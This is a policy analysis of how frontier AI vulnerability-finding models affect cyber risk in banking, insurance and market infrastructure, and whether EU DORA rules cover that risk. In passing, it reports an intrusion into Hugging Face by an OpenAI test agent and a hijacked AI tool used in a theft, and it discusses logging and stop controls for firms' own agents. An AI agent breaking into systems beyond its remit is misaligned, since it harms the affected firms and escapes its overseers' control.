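According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, an association of large financial firms, argues that banks should patch faster, even outside maintenance windows. It wants others to see planned downtime as responsible security practice, not as a failure. That seems right for a server the bank can stop for 20 minutes at night. The argument is weaker when a patch is faulty, because the downtime it causes isn't planned.

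A bank can sometimes reduce the risk until it installs the patch. In the payment example, it could block messages with long account fields before they reach the server, or cut the server off from every machine that doesn't need to connect to it. These measures are quicker to test than new software, but someone still has to work out what to block.

### The number of flaws

Most counts of software flaws use the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. A separate system scores severity from 0 to 10, with 9 or more counted as critical. Aldasoro and colleagues calculate that the catalogue gained about seven critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, though the last figure covers only seven weeks. They caution that the counts depend on the size of the software industry and on how many people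 are looking for flaws, so AI may not explain the whole rise.

The increase continued through the autumn. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws of all severities by 13 November (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, shows 57,883 for the first eight months of 2026. The CVE.ICU and Zero Day Clock counts together imply about 16,000 new flaws a month since the start of September, more than double the average for January to August.

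Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in catalogued flaws to people searching code with AI. Anthropic's programme accounts for very little of it, with 442 flaws by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which also raises the count, even if the software is no worse.

The number of flaws also overstates the growth in a bank's workload. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, mentions single updates that fix up to 1,000 flaws and argues that defenders learn little from such totals, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. A bank also installs such an update only once, however many flaws it fixes. The hypothetical team with 60 patches a week would struggle if each came as a separate update, but much less if they came in three bundles.

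Even so, firms were falling behind before the new models arrived. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches across all industries, and the 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 of them. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* summarises the main figures. Several of those figures concern the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

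| Verizon's measure | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Flaws on CISA's list that firms fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of listed flaws a firm had to patch | 11 | 16 |

Exploited software flaws became the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). Stolen credentials, previously the most common, fell to 13%. A simpler explanation than frontier AI is that firms had more flaws to patch and took longer to patch them. The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that the data predate the latest models. The backlog of unpatched flaws was already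 growing when Mythos Preview and its successors arrived.

### Most flaws are never used

The best evidence against alarm comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report by VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, the company added 1.4 flaws to the list for every 100 published, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. Attackers began exploiting about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Flaws found with the help of AI were no more dangerous than others, since attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061. Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery relative to the evidence so far.

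Christiaan Beek, head of intelligence at Rapid7, another security company, also says that company boards often confuse a surge in the discovery of vulnerabilities with a surge in their exploitation, which "hasn't materialized". AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

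This evidence is a good reason to doubt that attacks will grow as fast as the catalogue. It is also rather encouraging for the second invented bank, which receives 600 patches over ten weeks. At a rate of 1.4%, attackers would exploit only about eight of the flaws. The bank's team can install 400 patches in that time, far more than it needs to, provided it knows which eight matter. If it chose at random, about three of the eight would be among the 200 flaws left unpatched. The true number would probably be higher, because attackers prefer critical flaws to ordinary ones.

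The ratio of exploited to published flaws is less reassuring as a measure of danger. It fell partly because published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose by 10%. Zero Day Clock does not calculate this ratio, for the related reason that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates only the published count. If attackers eventually exploit 1.4% of the 100,000 flaws catalogued by mid-November, that will be about 1,400 flaws, compared with the 495 that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of the year. Exploitation often comes to light months after publication, so it is too early to know whether they will.

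A bank also has to learn which flaws matter before attackers reach it. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a medical records program, soon after researchers had published a batch of flaws in it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their entering the catalogue. Nearly four weeks later, CISA's list still did not include any of the OpenEMR flaws. Few banks run medical software, but a bank that relied on an official list to decide what was urgent could fix a flaw in a payment program too late.

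Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit published flaws differ widely, and they come from very different samples. Garrity puts the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Rapid7's average is three days, with 71% of the exploitation it tracked starting within a week. Garrity's figure draws on VulnCheck's 495 flaws, many of them in website software and a third in content management systems. Rapid7 followed 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, 34 of which required neither a password nor any action by a user. Rapid7's figure is more relevant for a server that anyone on the internet can reach. By that figure, a firm that took 43 days to complete a fix, the median Verizon reports, would be exposed for about 40 days, though the two figures come from different years and different sets of flaws.

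However, VulnCheck found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. This fits Google's finding that most of the recent growth comes from flaws with patches. Banks that patch quickly benefit, because the fix exists by the time most attacks begin.

### Who gains, and when

In the long run, defenders have good reason to expect to come out ahead. Software makers can run the same models on their code and fix many flaws before release. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects this to make code harder to exploit than ever. A maker also has to fix a flaw only once to protect every customer who installs the new version.

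Monthly security fixes for the web browser Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. They leave open whether the pace will stay high or fall as the remaining flaws run out. A fall would be the better sign for defenders, provided that searches with stronger models also found few flaws. Models also help after a break-in. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion by OpenAI's test agent, it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours, which would normally have taken days.

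The ESRB agrees that defensive uses will probably outweigh offensive ones eventually, as happened with earlier technologies. But it expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, a period it does not define in years.

Its reasoning is that the software banks already run presumably contains many undiscovered flaws, which remain until somebody patches or replaces that software, even if new programs are written better. An attacker with a model can start searching for these flaws immediately, and although a defender with the same model can find the same flaw on the same day, the defender then has to wait for a patch, test it and install it.

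The attacker's advantage grows with the number of firms that use the same software. If a program has 1,000 customers, one attacker can work out the flaw from the patch once and try the exploit on all of them. Each customer has to test the patch separately, and the attacker needs only one that has not yet installed it. Equal access to the models would therefore not remove this advantage, at least until firms can install patches about as quickly as attackers can study them.

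Anthropic's search for software flaws shows how far fixing them can lag behind finding them. When the company first described Mythos Preview's work, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic later reported over 23,000 findings, of which 442, or less than 2%, had CVE numbers by November. However, some findings may turn out not to be real flaws, and software makers can fix others without requesting a CVE number.

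Attackers' advantage will last longer against some firms than others. A large bank can spread the cost of security tools and specialists over a bigger business, while a small bank pays many of the same fixed costs from a smaller budget. The ESRB expects the burden to fall disproportionately on small firms. A small bank whose core system no longer receives patches may see little of the long-run benefit until it replaces that system.

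## How an attack could harm banks, insurers and securities markets

When an intruder takes control of a computer through an unpatched flaw, the financial damage depends on what that computer does and how the intruder uses it. Security specialists distinguish between losses of confidentiality (someone has copied data), availability (a system has stopped working) and integrity (someone has altered records). *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses this classification to work out who suffers. Stolen customer data mainly costs the bank that lost it. A shutdown also hurts the bank's customers and the other banks it was due to pay. Altered records can cause the same harm, and recovery may take much longer because the bank first has to establish which records are true.

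In the earlier example of the payment server, the intruder changed account numbers, but the bank itself shut the system down for two days. That was probably the right decision, but it disrupted all payments rather than just some.

### Banks

Theft is the simplest kind of harm. In 2016 thieves sent fraudulent messages over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and moved more than $100 million out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the New York Fed. A loss like this can be serious for the victim, but other banks can keep operating as before.

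An outage at one bank is more likely to spread to others because banks use the payments they receive to fund the ones they make. Large banks pay one another from their reserves, the balances they hold at the central bank. Suppose Bank B starts the day with $6 billion in reserves. It normally pays Bank A $5 billion and receives $5 billion back. One morning an intruder disables Bank A's system for sending payments, but Bank A can still receive them. Bank B pays as usual and ends the day with $1 billion. Bank A still owes it $5 billion, but Bank B can't spend that money yet. If Bank B has to pay Bank C $3 billion early the next day, it must borrow $2 billion or pay late, and then Bank C may run short too.

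Depositors might also try to withdraw their money. In an ordinary run, people rush because the first in the queue get paid in full. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that there is less to gain by rushing if a cyberattack has stopped withdrawals. But nobody outside the bank knows how far the damage extends, so customers may run on parts of its business that the attack never touched. The attack may also only delay a run, since depositors who have worried for two days can all withdraw when the system comes back.

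### The New York Fed's simulation

Eisenbach and colleagues estimated how far the effects of blocked payments could spread, using payment records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. They assumed, as in the example, that an attacked bank receives payments for a full day but can't send any. They counted another bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fell well below their usual level.

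Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee simulated an attack on each of the five most active US banks. In an early version of their paper, the attack impaired an average of only 6% of the other institutions, but those held 38% of all bank assets outside the attacked bank. The final version, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022, puts the average at 31% of the network, which is the better figure to use because they described the earlier results as preliminary. The more detailed results below come from the early version.

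The damage from an attack depends on its date. An attack on the worst days of the season did about 11% more harm than one on a typical day, and choosing the worst date for a particular bank added another 38%. An intruder who had spent weeks inside that bank's network might be able to work out that date from its payment records.

The harm also depends on how the other banks react. They might hold back payments to protect their reserves, which economists call liquidity hoarding. Hoarding raised the number of impaired banks only slightly, but the withheld payments averaged close to one day of US economic output and could exceed 2.5 times that amount.

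If the outage continued, the total shortfall grew from $122 billion on day one to $1 trillion on day five, about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. Some of the shortfall could become a permanent loss, for example if banks disputed payments the attack had interrupted. At the worst-affected banks, that loss would equal 37% of core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

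These estimates are several years old and cover one country. They describe the effects of a successful attack but not its likelihood. The simulation also leaves out the most obvious remedy, central bank lending to the banks that are short of funds. The $1 trillion is therefore best read as a rough measure of how much the central bank might have to lend.

### Insurers

An insurer can usually survive a day's outage more easily than a bank, because few policyholders need their money within the hour. Its data is a greater exposure. Ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, seems to hit insurers especially often, according to the ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The ESAs suggest that attackers target the large volumes of health and financial data that insurers hold. Customers cannot change a stolen medical history as they would a stolen password.

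Many insurers also pay for attacks on other companies, because they sell cyber insurance. Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms and charges each €10,000 a year, which brings in €100 million. In a normal year, one firm in 100 suffers an attack, and each attack costs the insurer €500,000, so it can expect about 100 claims totalling €50 million. If the attacks are independent, the number of claims will almost always be between 70 and 130, so the insurer should rarely pay more than about €65 million.

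Now suppose 1,000 of these firms use the same program, and an attacker exploits one flaw in it to break into all of them. The insurer owes €500 million, five times its annual premiums. Selling more policies would not help, because the new customers might use the program too. Frontier AI models increase this risk because they make such mass attacks easier.

Insurers limit such losses by capping what each policy pays, excluding some kinds of attack and buying insurance of their own, called reinsurance. If a reinsurer covers several insurers, the same flaw may hit all of them. Exclusions leave the loss with the policyholder, which may then have trouble repaying its bank. An insurer with very large claims may have to sell bonds or shares quickly to pay them, which requires working securities markets.

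### Exchanges, clearing houses and settlement systems

If an insurer sells €10 million of government bonds, the trade passes through several institutions. An exchange or another trading venue matches the insurer with a buyer. A clearing house may step in between the two, so that each is protected if the other fails to deliver. A settlement system moves the bonds to the buyer and the cash to the insurer, and a central securities depository records the new owner.

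These institutions, together with payment systems, make up financial market infrastructure. The ESRB considers them particularly vulnerable because they are "less substitutable" than other firms. A customer whose bank is down may have an account at another, and a trader can sometimes use a different exchange. But if a depository loses its record of who owns which bonds, another can't simply take over.

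A clearing house is a dangerous target because it collects collateral from its members every day, based on their trades and current prices. An intruder who altered the record of those trades could make it demand too much from some members and too little from others. If an attack stopped it from calculating the amounts, members would not know what they owed while prices kept moving.

A hardware fault, not an attack, caused such an outage in Europe on 27 February 2025. A storage component failed in TARGET, the group of systems that the euro area's central banks run for payments and securities. The ESAs describe the fault as unprecedented in similar systems worldwide. Large payments stopped for about ten hours and securities settlement for about eight. Some people received their salaries or pensions late. The central banks switched to a second site and checked the integrity of the data before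 they restarted.

Recovery from an attack could well take longer than recovery from a hardware fault, when the operators have good reason to trust the second site. After an attack, they would have to find out whether the intruder had also got into that site or had altered the data before it was copied there.

Some infrastructures have a substitute, but an expensive one. CHIPS, a private US payment system, reduces the amount its members have to send by offsetting what they owe each other. If one bank owes another $100 million and the other owes it $90 million, a single payment of $10 million can settle both debts. Without offsetting, the banks would have to send a total of $190 million. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if a system like CHIPS failed and banks moved to Fedwire, they would have to process extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves.

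### Shared suppliers and overlapping attacks

Banks that do no business with each other can still fail together if they use the same supplier. In the New York Fed simulation, an attack on a service provider with several large and medium-sized clients impaired banks holding 60% of assets on average, compared with 38% for an attack on a single large bank.

Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, suffered an apparent ransomware attack in March 2020. It disconnected its servers to contain the attack, which cut off some of its customers' access to payments. Accidents can have the same effect. The FSB speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a Google Cloud failure in London that disrupted the financial company Revolut's app, card payments and cash withdrawals, along with services at several other firms.

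An outage at a shared supplier outside the technology sector, such as an electricity company, can also stop a bank from serving customers, even if the bank's own systems keep running. During the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the main banks' data centres ran on backup generators, but many customers couldn't use the banks' services because their internet connections were down and shops' card terminals had run out of battery.

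The reach of a flaw in shared software depends largely on the program's market share. That share is hard to know in advance, because a bank may buy a product without knowing which open-source components its maker used. AI may become another shared dependency. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats* raises the possibility that much of the financial system will rely on the same few AI models and cloud services, and so share their vulnerabilities.

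Small banks matter more in this network than their size suggests. Eisenbach and colleagues found that on 9% of days, a group of US banks with less than $10 billion in assets each would have impaired at least one of the largest institutions if they had failed to pay. When they included the US branches of foreign banks of that size, the figure rose to 72%. This supports the European Systemic Risk Board's concern that the weakest link could affect the stability of the whole system.

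Attacks can also overlap without a shared supplier, because there are more of them. According to the ESRB, stability has depended on attacks "rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping". Suppose a country has 100 banks, and attackers disable each one on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Two or more banks would be down together on about two days a year. If attacks succeeded three times as often, this would happen on about 13 days a year. Overlaps increase much faster than successful attacks, so a system that copes easily with today's number of outages may not cope with three times as many.

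### Loss of confidence

A loss of confidence can spread the harm to firms that have not been attacked. Suppose Bank A announces that intruders broke in through a flaw in a widely used program. Customers of Bank B, which uses the same program, can't tell whether it has installed the patch or whether someone is already inside. Bank B may not know either, since intruders can stay hidden for months. Moving money elsewhere is easy, so it can be a sensible precaution even if Bank B is healthy.

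The ESRB is as worried about repeated incidents as about a single disaster. Several short outages could make the whole system seem fragile and lead people to move their money to other banks or countries. Constant attacks could also gradually reduce firms' profits, as they spend more on security and less on their business. A bank with lower profits has less to absorb losses, including those from bad loans.

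### Three hypothetical scenarios

In July 2026 the ESRB published three scenarios of how such an attack might unfold. It presented them "without any implied likelihood".

| | Erosion of trust | Intelligence gathering | Coordinated disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Criminal groups, some linked to states | Highly capable states | A state with less advanced cyber capabilities |
| Targets | Smaller banks, non-bank firms, crypto firms | Large EU banks and financial authorities | Payment, clearing and settlement systems |
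| Aim | Money | Secrets | Damage to the financial system |
| Outcome | Deposits move to larger banks | EU firms lose business to foreign rivals | Severe, system-wide disruption |

In the first scenario, criminals steal from weakly defended firms. Some crypto companies go bankrupt and authorities have to intervene at one failing bank, but the wider system absorbs the losses. The lasting damage is that customers and rating agencies lose faith in small banks as a group.

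In the second scenario, everything keeps working, but within three months foreign intelligence services have gained lasting access to the systems of most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice anomalies but mostly dismiss them as noise, while the central banks still believe that nobody has broken in. Foreign companies use the stolen information to win contracts and anticipate their European rivals' plans.

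Only the third scenario ends in systemic disruption, and only after a long series of failures. A state obtains a frontier model, and intelligence analysts wrongly expect the state to attack military and energy targets. Instead, it breaks into several market infrastructures unnoticed and attacks them at the same time, while spreading false information to frighten the public. It then leaks the model so that criminals can join in. The infrastructures' backup arrangements can't withstand an attack on that scale.

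In its scenarios, the ESRB assumed that attackers would struggle to get a strong model, or that only a few states would have one. But since November 2026 anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong model. This makes the first scenario more plausible, because criminals no longer have to buy models of doubtful quality on the dark web. It makes the second less plausible as written, although a state could still have a better model than the public. For the third, the ESRB assumed that European defenders have nothing comparable to the attacker's model, but they can download Kimi too.

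### The record so far

DORA requires financial firms to report major ICT-related incidents, so the EU has a fairly broad record of them. The ESAs counted 3,383 in 2025, the first year of reporting.

| Feature of the incident | Share of major incidents in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Involved a system failure | 51% |
| Affected more than one country | 31% |
| Began with a failure at a third party | 29% |
| Affected other financial firms | Under 18% |
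| Was a cybersecurity incident | 10% |
| Affected more than a million transactions | 1% |

The 3,383 reports cover fewer separate events, because every affected firm files its own. A single failure at a supplier that serves many small banks can produce dozens of reports. Most incidents did little damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 of the firm's clients, if any, and about half cost the firm less than €1,000, though some firms probably left staff time out of their figures.

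About 340 incidents, or 10% of the total, were cybersecurity incidents. A third of these were denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, without having to break in. Another 31%, or roughly 100, involved the theft or manipulation of data, which is closer to what frontier models could make easier.

The ESAs take the low number of cyber incidents as a sign that firms' defences work. An earlier EBA survey is consistent with this view, as the share of banks with at least one successful attack that caused a major incident fell from 35% to 28%. The incident record is also mildly reassuring about contagion, since more than four in five incidents affected no other financial firm.

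But all of this happened before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Firms can report only the attacks they notice, so the ESRB's second scenario would produce no reports while it was under way. The ESAs also left out about 15% of the incidents firms had notified, because the final reports had not arrived by February 2026. If complicated attacks take longest to investigate, the missing reports may cover some of the most serious incidents.

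The evidence for 2026 is patchier. The clearest case in finance is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance in late October, in which hackers hijacked an AI tool. It was a large loss for one company but does not appear to have had systemic effects. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the UK financial system as resilient and spillovers across markets as limited. It attributed the market strains since July mainly to energy prices, government debt and changing expectations about AI companies' earnings. The Bank would surely have also listed an attack that had seriously disrupted UK payments.

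### How authorities rate the danger

Financial authorities have nevertheless become more worried. The ESRB's General Board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and raised the rating to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the two assessments.

In August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He warned that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" enough to undermine confidence across the whole financial system (FSB, 2026). In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he linked the danger especially to the small number of suppliers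 on which many firms depend.

In July the Bank of England wrote that advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. By November it considered these risks "a more prominent threat", citing more sophisticated AI agents and better open-weight models.

The foreword to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) links higher operational risk to cyber threats and to heavy reliance on a few suppliers. In the same issue, Wendelborn (2026) covers AI and cybersecurity in more detail. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), Wendelborn thinks AI could favour attackers and warns that even well-defended banks are at risk if they can't get the most advanced models.

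The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is most concerned about many firms failing together. Digital Watch's *AI cyber capabilities raise risk of correlated financial system failures, IMF warns* describes an IMF analysis in which AI-enabled attacks make it hard for firms to borrow, threaten their solvency and disrupt payments.

The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage for some time, but Spain's central bank considers the balance between AI-driven attack and defence "uncertain" (Banco de España, 2026). The data on exploited flaws fit the Spanish view fairly well, while tests of what models can do and the slowness of patching support the ESRB's.

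Weaknesses in banks' own defences are a more immediate concern. The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and ICT deficiencies at 92% of the lenders it examined and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The review covered the euro area's largest banks, and smaller ones may well have weaker defences.

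## The argument for treating the threat as ICT risk

EU authorities want banks to fix these weaknesses, and to prepare for AI-driven attacks, under the rules on ICT risk that already apply to them. They mostly state this classification without arguing for it. Anyone who wants the full argument has to assemble it from several documents and fill the gaps by inference. It has five premises:

1. An AI-driven attack harms a firm through its computer systems, so it meets DORA's definition of ICT risk whatever tool the attacker used. This is an inference from the law's wording.
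2. The rules are technology-neutral, so they apply to any technology. The ESAs state this directly.
3. AI makes known risks faster and larger but adds no entirely new ones. The ECB states this directly.
4. Firms must already have the controls that reduce the risk. Authorities come close to saying this when they ask firms to strengthen existing controls.
5. The existing rules apply now, while a new category would take years, duplicate existing duties and tie the law to one generation of technology. This is a reconstruction, though DORA's history supports it.

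### The harm arrives through the firm's systems

DORA's definition of ICT risk does not depend on how the attacker works, so the bank in the payment example would have the same duties if an AI model had written the exploit. Article 18 also requires firms to classify an incident by its effects, such as how many clients it affected, how long it lasted, how far it spread and what it cost. The bank often won't know what tools the attacker used, but it can classify the incident without that information because none of the criteria concerns them.

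The definition is broad, since nearly everything a bank does involves a computer, but it excludes enough to be useful. For example, it does not cover a borrower's default unrelated to a computer failure. A bank might have been able to argue in 2024 that AI-driven attacks were not "reasonably identifiable", as the definition requires, but that would be hard now that the ECB has written to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks about them.

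A better objection is that the definition describes where the harm occurs but not its source. Calling the threat ICT risk puts the duties on banks, although part of the danger comes from the companies that build and release the models. In response, the ESAs point beyond DORA to the AI Act, which imposes transparency, documentation and cybersecurity duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the ESRB, the AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world once they place a model on the EU market or someone uses its output in the EU.

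That answer is fair for models that stay on their developers' computers, but weaker for a downloadable model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer can no longer control. Much then depends on the victim's own defences, which DORA regulates.

### Technology neutrality

A technology-neutral rule sets out what a firm must achieve or have in place without naming a particular technology. DORA requires firms to have documented policies for patches, for example, but does not list patching tools or kinds of attack. The EU chose this approach deliberately, and explains in DORA's recitals that it defined ICT services broadly to "keep pace with technological developments". Article 13 also requires all but the smallest firms to monitor new technology and keep their methods up to date, so that they can combat "current or new forms of cyber-attacks". The new forms presumably include attacks by AI models.

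The EU does not apply this principle everywhere. The AI Act regulates one technology by name because it addresses the companies that build it, whereas a bank has to withstand attacks of every kind.

Rules with neutral wording can still rest on assumptions about how fast threats change. Under DORA, firms must review their risk scenarios and their framework for managing ICT risk at least once a year, and most must test their recovery plans just as often. A yearly minimum is reasonable if attackers' abilities change slowly, but at the pace AISI estimated, models would be able to complete tasks several times longer by the next yearly review. A bank that reviewed its scenarios in March 2026 would meet the minimum without another review until March 2027, even though Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only weeks after the first.

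DORA partly deals with this problem. Firms must review their ICT risk framework at least once a year, and also after a major incident or when a supervisor tells them to, so supervisors can demand more frequent reviews without a new law. Firms must also identify sources of ICT risk "on a continuous basis".

DORA does not specify how many days firms have to patch a vulnerability. A firm can have a documented patching policy whether it takes three days or 43 to complete a fix. The ESAs suggest continuous scanning and more frequent tests, but in an annex that adds no binding requirements. Neutral wording keeps the law from becoming obsolete, but somebody still has to decide how quickly firms should patch.

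### Faster and larger, but not new

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks on 7 July that the latest developments "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). She described the change as a long-term shift, not a risk from any single tool.

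Authorities outside the EU have taken a similar position. In a joint statement in May, the UK's finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority wrote that frontier AI models' abilities, if used maliciously, "amplify cyber threats" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Canada's banking supervisor addressed frontier AI in a technology risk bulletin, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

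The ESRB used much stronger language in its June warning, published on the same day as Buch's letter. *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) calls the models' abilities "a paradigm shift in the cybersecurity domain". In its longer July analysis, the ESRB writes that these abilities change the "nature and magnitude" of cyber risks. If AI changes the nature of the risk, the ICT risk category may no longer fit.

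Faster attacks can indeed change the kind of threat a bank faces. The bank in the earlier example, which took 14 days to install a critical patch, could reduce its exposure by working faster. But if it needs two days to test a patch safely even in an emergency, it can't patch before attackers who need less than two days to exploit the flaw. Until the patch is installed, it has to rely on other defences, such as blocking suspicious messages, isolating the server or detecting the intruder quickly.

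So the ESRB has a point, but in this example AI changes only the kind of defence the bank needs. The attack still comes through a flaw in the payment server and still alters account numbers. AI would undermine the classification only if it caused a different type of harm or reached the firm by a route other than its systems. The ESRB claims neither. It adopts DORA's definition of ICT risk in the warning and places the paradigm shift within cybersecurity. It also used an existing scale when it raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe".

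The ECB and the ESRB seem to differ slightly on how much is new. In 2020 the ESRB named the speed, scale and malicious intent of cyber threats as possible reasons an incident might spread through the financial system. In its 2026 warning, it writes that frontier models amplify all three and are also "a new source of propagation", but it does not explain what the new source consists of.

Autonomy is the most likely candidate for a new kind of risk, since Crisanto and colleagues list it alongside speed and scale as a reason to call the models a "step change". A model that chooses its own targets could spread an attack in ways no human planned. This would be a new way for disruption to spread, which matters a great deal to an authority that oversees the whole financial system. But for a bank that owns a payment server, the risk is still that someone or something breaks into it.

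### Inherent risk and the controls that reduce it

The ESRB writes that the models increase "inherent ICT risk". Inherent risk is a standard term for risk before controls such as patching, strong passwords and backups, and residual risk is what remains after them. The Basel Committee expects each business unit in a bank to identify its inherent risks, put controls in place and report the residual risk.

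Suppose a bank would suffer ten serious break-ins a year without controls, and its controls stop 90% of them. Its inherent risk is ten break-ins and its residual risk is one. If AI triples the number of attacks and the controls work as well as before, the bank will suffer three break-ins a year. To get back to one, it would have to stop 29 of every 30 attacks, or about 97%. If faster attacks also cut the controls' success rate to 80%, the bank would suffer six.

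The phrase "inherent ICT risk" covers only the rise from ten attacks to 30, but much of the ESRB's analysis is about controls that stop working. For example, attackers can exploit flaws before firms patch them. The ESRB describes firms' current methods for managing flaws as "ill-suited" to large numbers of serious ones. A board that heard only about higher inherent risk might assume that its controls still worked as well as before.

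DORA already requires a control for most of the ways in which AI makes attacks worse.

| What AI-driven attacks make worse | What DORA already requires |
|---|---|
| Attackers exploit flaws soon after a patch comes out | Documented policies for patches and updates |
| Intruders move quickly from machine to machine | Network connections that the firm can cut instantly |
| Attacks run at any hour without a human operator | Prompt detection of unusual activity, with automatic alerts |
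| Intruders alter or destroy records | Backups, separate systems for restoring them, and checks on the data |
| Attack methods keep changing | Continuous monitoring of new technology and its effect on security |

UK guidance from June 2026 supports this premise. It comes from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together banks, insurers, market infrastructures and authorities. According to Crisanto and colleagues, its central message is that the necessary controls are largely established practice, but firms must now carry them out faster and more intensively. The group expects the time to fix flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

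Required controls do not always work in practice, and the ECB found weaknesses at 92% of the lenders it examined. This is a reason to enforce the existing rules rather than write new ones, because a bank that neglects patching under DORA would be unlikely to patch sooner under a law about AI.

Conflicts between the controls are a more serious problem. The article that requires patching policies also requires firms to record, test, assess and approve every change to their systems. DORA lets firms base this process on a risk assessment, so a bank can presumably use a shorter procedure for an urgent patch than for a new mobile app. Buch also encourages procedures that allow rapid fixes while keeping systems stable. Neither DORA nor Buch specifies how much testing a bank may skip when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

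The existing list of controls also has gaps where firms use their own AI agents. Crisanto and colleagues write that such agents call for "targeted additions", including an inventory of agents, logs of what they do, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop them. A supervisor could derive some of these from DORA, which limits access to what legitimate tasks require, but its drafters presumably had employees in mind. The claim that firms are already required to have the right controls is therefore stronger for outside attacks than for a firm's own agents.

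### What a new category would cost

New rules can take years, as DORA did. The ESAs called for EU action on ICT risk in finance in April 2019. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022, and firms began reporting incidents under it in 2025, about six years after the ESAs' advice. At the same pace, a law on AI-driven attacks begun in April 2026 would take effect around 2032. By comparison, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra came only seven months apart.

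A separate category would also duplicate work. The EU wrote DORA partly to consolidate its rules, because firms with several licences faced overlapping requirements and might have to report the same incident more than once. If AI-driven attacks had their own reporting form, a bank would first have to find out whether the intruder had used AI. Mixed cases, such as the partly manual attack on Mexican government agencies, would be especially hard to classify.

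The law would then need to define which AI it covered. The ESRB's July analysis used Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples because they were the only such models companies had announced, but said its reasoning applied to any comparable model. A law that relied on a list of models or a fixed test score would have trouble covering all comparable models.

Technologies other than AI could also change cyberattacks. Buch plans a separate letter on quantum computers, which threaten today's encryption. If each new technology had its own risk category, a bank might soon have to protect the same payment server under several categories.

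All of this gives authorities good reasons to use the existing category, but it is not evidence that AI-driven attacks belong there. If they were a different type of risk, slow legislation would not make them ICT risk.

The argument also omits the options between today's rules and an entirely new regime. Much of DORA's detail is in technical standards, which the ESAs draft and the European Commission adopts. The ESAs had about 13 months to draft the standards on managing ICT risk, far less time than the whole law took. The drawbacks of a new category are therefore a strong argument against a separate regime for AI-driven attacks, but a weak one against a specific addition, such as a time limit for urgent patches.

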